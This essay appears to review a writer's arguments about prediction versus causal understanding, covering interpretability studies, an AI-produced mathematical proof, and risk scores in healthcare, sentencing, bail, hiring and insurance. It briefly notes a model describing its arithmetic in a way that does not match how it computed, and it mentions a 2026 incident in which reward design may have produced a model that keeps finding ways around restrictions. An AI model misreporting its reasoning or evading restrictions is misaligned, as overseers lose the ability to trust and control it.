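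The strongest reply to him is that "optimisation" describes how developers produce a model, not what the finished model does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced activity inside one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its answer, Austin, depended on an intermediate step that represented Texas. Replacing that activity with the pattern for California changed the answer to Sacramento. In another test, the model had a candidate rhyme, "rabbit", active before it produced the first word of a line of verse. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line with a different ending.

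These experiments test causes, which is the kind of evidence missing in District N, although the causes are inside the model rather than in the world. They show that "it only matches surface patterns" is a poor description of those outputs. The findings are limited, since the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The same study also supports Malik's warning about readable explanations. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A user who relied on that clear explanation would have been wrong about how the model got the answer.

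Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee that a model has captured the process behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it forecast the planets' positions well. They then trained it further to output the forces acting on the planets. The formula that best fitted those outputs was not Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. This was a small specialised model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the largest language models, but it comes close to directly demonstrating Malik's distinction between prediction and explanation.

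Whether a word correctly describes a system's mechanism is a separate question from whether the system can do the task, but sceptics have often used their answer to the first to answer the second. The Bayes Centre's *The reality of Generative AI* argues that genuinely novel insight from language models is "arguably impossible" because they recombine patterns in text. In a lecture covered in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender, a computational linguist, said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance".

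Mathematics now provides a clear counterexample to both claims. Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many rules, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some of these puzzles nearly all the rules can hold at once, and in others almost none can. The conjecture states that no efficient method can always tell the two kinds apart, unless a class of hard problems can also be solved efficiently. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

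OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Chance can't plausibly explain a long proof that passes this check. If each of 1,000 steps independently had a 99% chance of being right, the whole proof would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. Bender's remark is easier to defend if it means that training a model to imitate text doesn't train it to say what is true. But developers now also train models by rewarding answers that pass a check, and in mathematics passing the check can be very close to being true.

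In Malik's terms, there is little gap here between proxy and construct, because a proof that passes Lean is almost exactly what a mathematician wants to establish, as long as the formal statement matches the conjecture. Kapoor and colleagues similarly say their checklist may be less useful than direct verification where a result is easy to verify. The proof therefore shows that the system can do this kind of work. It leaves open whether the system understands mathematics the way Moshkovitz does, because people disagree about whether understanding means reliable performance, a certain kind of internal model or conscious experience.

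A narrower rule about vocabulary fits this evidence better than a ban on human terms does. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, objects when researchers write that a model shows "language understanding" and mean that it scored well on a multiple-choice test. Several of her examples of what models can't do are out of date, but the rule doesn't depend on them. It also applies to descriptions that understate what a system did. "The system proved the conjecture" is true and more precise than "the system only predicts text".

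How people describe an AI incident also influences how they respond to it. Columbia University's *Talks & Media* lists a September 2026 comment to the Associated Press on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The comment attributes the incident to reward design and lax security, and denies that it was evidence of "autonomous intent". That description directs attention to things the developers can change. But if their reward design has produced a model that keeps finding ways around restrictions, the security team may predict its next step better by asking what it is trying to achieve than by inspecting its weights.

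## Why does he oppose using predictions to judge people?

For Malik, a problem of validity can become an ethical one, as it did with the healthcare model that used cost as a proxy for illness. American hospitals used the model's scores to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They calculated that removing this gap would raise the proportion of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

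A hospital could correctly read the score as a forecast of its bills, but using it to rank who needed care caused harm. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer on a version that accounted for health as well as cost, and it removed most of the bias. The case is therefore evidence against a badly chosen label more than against prediction itself.

A better label is harder to find for crime. Arrests and convictions depend on where police patrol and whom prosecutors charge, as well as on who breaks the law. Suppose 10 in every 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police catch 40% of offenders in the first, which they patrol more heavily, and 20% in the second. The records will show 4 offenders per 100 people in the first and 2 in the second. A model fitted to those records will estimate twice the risk for people in the first neighbourhood, and testing it on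 more records from the same police will seem to confirm the difference.

### Scores describe groups

Malik would object to many risk scores even if the labels were perfect, because one person's score is based on what happened to other people. Statistical models work with central tendencies, which are the typical values of groups, such as the mean or the most common category.

Malik argues that "personalized" medicine and "individualized" risk scores only sort people into finer and finer bins. Suppose a court has records of 10,000 past defendants. Ten yes-or-no facts about each defendant, such as whether the person had a job, create 1,024 possible groups, with about ten people in each on average. Fourteen facts create 16,384 groups, more than there are defendants, so many groups are empty, and a group of one shows only what happened to that person. A model fills these gaps by assuming that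 people with nearly the same record tend to behave alike, so a new defendant's score still summarises what others did.

Malik thinks that judging people by predictions invariably punishes those who are far from typical. The US Air Force once designed seats for the average pilot, but it found that no real pilot matched the averages and switched to adjustable seats. He doubts that large institutions can adjust to people in the same way. Treating everyone as an individual might require giving up scale and central control, which he admits would be "a very different picture of civilization".

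Human judges also generalise. A judge who releases a defendant because he has a steady job is relying on what people with steady jobs usually do. But a judge can also consider a fact that the data doesn't include, such as that the defendant missed an earlier hearing because she was giving birth. This is a good reason to let people present such facts, but it doesn't show that a judge without a score will treat defendants any less as members of a group.

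### Can a model be unfair when the data are sound?

In 2019, the Berkman Klein Center announced an essay that asked whether statistical models can marginalise people independently of the data. The *Hierarchy* draws on a 2019 blog post that is probably the same essay, and answers the question most directly in its discussion of central tendency. Developers usually choose the model with the lowest average error. Malik calls this a commitment to efficiency and to a kind of utilitarianism, and says it is neither natural nor inevitable.

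The choice can matter even when the data are accurate and leave nobody out. Suppose a model must give everyone the same number, and the true value is 10 for 900 people and 20 for another 100. The number with the lowest average squared error is 11, which is wrong by 1 for the majority and by 9 for the minority. A variable that separates the two groups would solve the problem, but the developers may not have one.

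The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a paper named after a slogan from British protests over exam grades. She was responding to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who had said on Twitter that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. Stinson's counterexample is alphabetical order. Toronto-area school boards used it to assign children to online classes in 2020, but they were slow to hire enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, so the bias came from using alphabetical order to assign places.

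The same rule is harmless for arranging queues at a conference, so Stinson judges an algorithm together with its task. Looking only at the data would have missed the remedy in Toronto, which was a different rule, such as random order. A defender of LeCun could still blame the officials who chose the rule, but that is partly a dispute about what "algorithm" means.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

The main argument Malik disputes is the case for "umbrella problems", decisions that need a prediction but no knowledge of causes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues made this case in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015). The paper contrasts carrying an umbrella with doing a rain dance, which makes sense only if dancing causes rain. Obermeyer, who later exposed the faulty healthcare model, was one of its four authors.

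They express the difference in a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff. The effect of the decision on the payoff is then:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the decision, and ∂Y/∂X₀ is the decision's effect on the outcome. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on whether it rains, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero. The umbrella's direct benefit depends on whether it rains, so deciding whether to carry one is purely a problem of predicting Y. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so its value depends entirely on ∂Y/∂X₀, that is, on whether dancing causes rain.

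Their example is hip and knee replacement for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who will soon die of something else. They fitted a model to 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from past insurance claims, and tested it on 32,695 others. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk of death, about 24% died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 4.2% of all patients.

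In a simulation, they gave these patients' operations to eligible people at lower risk. Across Medicare, this avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, more than three for every futile operation avoided. This is an example of what Malik means by applying a group's typical outcome to each member. Whether the delays are acceptable depends on how long these people would wait and how much the people who took their places would gain.

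Kleinberg and colleagues list five further examples, and Malik objects to three of them:

- **Teachers.** Predicting which teacher will add the most value is, he says, a question about what causes teachers to add value, and test scores are an unreliable measure of learning. The point about test scores is stronger. A school choosing between two applicants needs to know who will teach better, and it can use that answer without knowing why.
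- **Restaurant inspections.** Inspectors could use online reviews to decide where to go, but restaurants can manipulate reviews and change their behaviour once they know how inspectors choose.
- **Credit.** Creditworthiness is a construct, and lenders' proxies for it have a history of increasing inequality. The umbrella condition can also fail here. Narayanan and Salganik (2020), in *Limits to prediction*, point out that a bank may charge a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

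The trouble with reviews is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lenders keep their scoring formulas secret partly for this reason. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has replied that in a well-designed system, any attempt by borrowers to raise their scores would also make them better borrowers. Malik doubts that lenders would build such a system, because repayment depends heavily on circumstances that borrowers can't control, and a lender that ignored those circumstances would lose money.

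This creates a dilemma for anyone designing a score. People can game the inputs they control, but using inputs they can't control penalises them for their circumstances. Some inputs largely avoid this dilemma, such as paying bills on time, which is under many people's control and hard to fake.

Malik considers the breast cancer model a better candidate for a prediction policy problem. Patients can't easily manipulate their gene activity, and the trial tested what happened when doctors acted on the score. But doctors give chemotherapy to change the outcome, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. By Kleinberg and colleagues' formula, the hospital needed to know the treatment's effect as well as the patient's risk, and the trial measured that effect. The example therefore supports experiments more than it supports using correlations alone.

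### Risk scores in court

Virginia abolished parole in 1994, which lengthened prison stays for violent offenders. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, the state adopted risk scores to offset this by imprisoning fewer nonviolent offenders.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores led to no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. They compared sentences in about 64,600 cases, before and after the scores were introduced, for offenders who were eligible for a score and others who were not. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) reports estimated changes of about +1 percentage point in the incarceration rate and +0.8 points in reoffending within three years, neither clearly different from zero.

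One reason may be that the score contained little information. A common measure of such a score is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would get 50%, and Virginia's score got 57.9%. Stevenson and Doleac then built a more flexible model with many more variables, including race, but it reached only 59.1%, so better software would not have helped much. They point out that the people in the sample were hard to tell apart because they were fairly alike, all convicted of low-level nonviolent offences.

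Judges also departed from the score in consistent ways. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, Black defendants received sentences about an eighth longer than others, after also controlling for the judge and a second risk score. Young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter, although youth is strongly associated with reoffending. Malik thinks the leniency towards the young reflects a reasonable view of their culpability, and contrasts it with the lack of similar mercy for people facing racism.

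It is less clear whether the scores made racial inequality worse. Malik reports, from an earlier version of the study, that Black defendants' sentences grew by 17% among the judges who used the scores most. That version (Stevenson and Doleac 2019) found no statewide effect on racial gaps. The newer appendix gives small statewide estimates for sentence length, which change from negative to positive depending on the years included. These results don't rule out an increase in the courts that relied most on the scores, but the 17% figure shouldn't be applied to Virginia as a whole.

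In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, following the scores strictly would instead have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which low-risk offenders became more likely to avoid incarceration but judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

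The strongest evidence against his view comes from bail in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) estimated that a model could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42% without more crime. It could do so while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. "Crime" is a loose word here, because the model predicts failure to appear in court, according to a US government summary from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, also titled *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Courts record missed hearings directly, so their records measure the intended outcome more closely than arrests measure crime.

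The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may also have jailed some of them for reasons that are missing from the records. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, and Kleinberg and colleagues made use of this. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The model picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The model therefore chooses only among people whose behaviour after release is on record.

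This design answers the most obvious objection, but the result is still a simulation of what would happen if courts followed the model. Judges may also have aims other than preventing missed hearings, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later analysis by Ashesh Rambachan, which estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is evidence of a real human failing, though the study could not show it in every judge.

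Evidence from courts that use scores is mixed. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that if the judges who seldom follow recommendations did so more often, they could release more people with no effect on public safety, and racial disparities in detention would shrink. Albright (2024) found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases, perhaps because the recommendation shielded judges from blame if a released person committed a violent offence. An earlier draft (Albright, 2023) reported that these recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges differed in how closely they followed them.

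A randomised trial in Wisconsin gives less support to the scores. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing a judge the risk score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with the language model they tried, would have made the decisions worse. The New York result therefore may not hold for a simpler score in another court.

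Some defendants miss hearings for ordinary reasons, such as having to look after a child. Narayanan and Salganik suggest that a court could offer childcare instead of predicting who will fail to appear, an option that none of these comparisons covers.

### Hiring

In the *Hierarchy*, Malik develops cases about credit, insurance and sentencing, but gives no detailed case about hiring. His closest remark is about university admissions, where he follows the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman in saying that criteria for "merit" are subjective and may themselves discriminate. Narayanan and Salganik raise the same problem for employers by asking who counts as a good employee. A company may use performance reviews as the label, but those record managers' opinions.

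In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested several ways of screening applications to a large American company. A standard model, fitted to past applicants, selected people the company was more likely to hire than those its recruiters had picked, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. The researchers then built a model that gave extra weight to applicants about whom the data were uncertain, so that the company would learn more about people it had rarely interviewed. This model also improved on the recruiters' hiring rate, and it increased diversity.

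The standard model's result fits Malik's warning that optimising for past success tends to preserve the status quo. The other model shows that this isn't inevitable, because its designers still used predictions but changed the objective. Neither result shows who would have done the job best, because the measure of quality was whether the company hired the person.

### Fairness and the alternatives to prediction

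Much research on fairness in machine learning tries to adjust models so that their errors or decisions are more equal across groups. Malik says this work "perhaps concedes too much", because it assumes that institutions will, or should, use correlations to decide how to treat people. He supports this with the history of insurance.

In the late nineteenth century, American life insurers charged Black customers more. Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts, proposed a ban. A lawyer opposing it cited death rates from the 1870 census, 17.28 for Black Americans and 14.74 for white Americans, and said the higher prices were a matter of business. Chappelle's allies answered that figures shaped by slavery and its aftermath did not show what Black people in Massachusetts could achieve as equals. The bill passed, although its supporters had not shown that the death rates were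 wrong.

Insurers had more success in the 1970s and 1980s, when civil rights and feminist campaigners accused them of discrimination. The industry promoted "actuarial fairness", the principle that people should each pay for their own risk. Malik argues that regulation became much harder once campaigners accepted that insurers could have their own definition of fairness. He cites research showing that American car insurers rely more on drivers' postal codes than on their driving records, which raises prices for many people who can least afford them.

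Malik draws on Hellman for a moral test that doesn't depend on accuracy. She argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them by denying their equal moral worth, whatever the decision-maker intended. In her view, a trait's relevance isn't enough to justify different treatment, because "relevant" can simply mean correlated. Malik extends her test to any classification that harms people's ability to survive, thrive and change in ways they choose.

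His version is too broad as it stands. It would seem to rule out refusing a pilot's licence to someone with failing eyesight. Hellman's own test handles that case better, since the refusal doesn't treat the applicant as a lesser person. But people will often disagree about what demeans someone, and a lender can't easily check whether its scores do.

Malik suggests that real fairness might mean sharing risk collectively, or directing resources to the people at highest risk. Someone with a high predicted risk of missing court could then be given a lift to the hearing instead of being jailed. He therefore objects less to calculating risk than to penalizing people for it.

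Defenders of prediction reply that critics should judge human decisions by the same standards. Lenders before the 1960s relied on impressions of "character", which Malik calls "far from fair", and judges in Virginia gave Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score. A fair comparison would examine how accurate each method is, whether it treats people unequally and whether they can challenge the result. The reply is strong for bail, because a judge has to release or detain each defendant with or without a score. It is weaker for insurance, because a government can require insurers to charge everyone the same price, and then nobody has to predict which customers will cost more.
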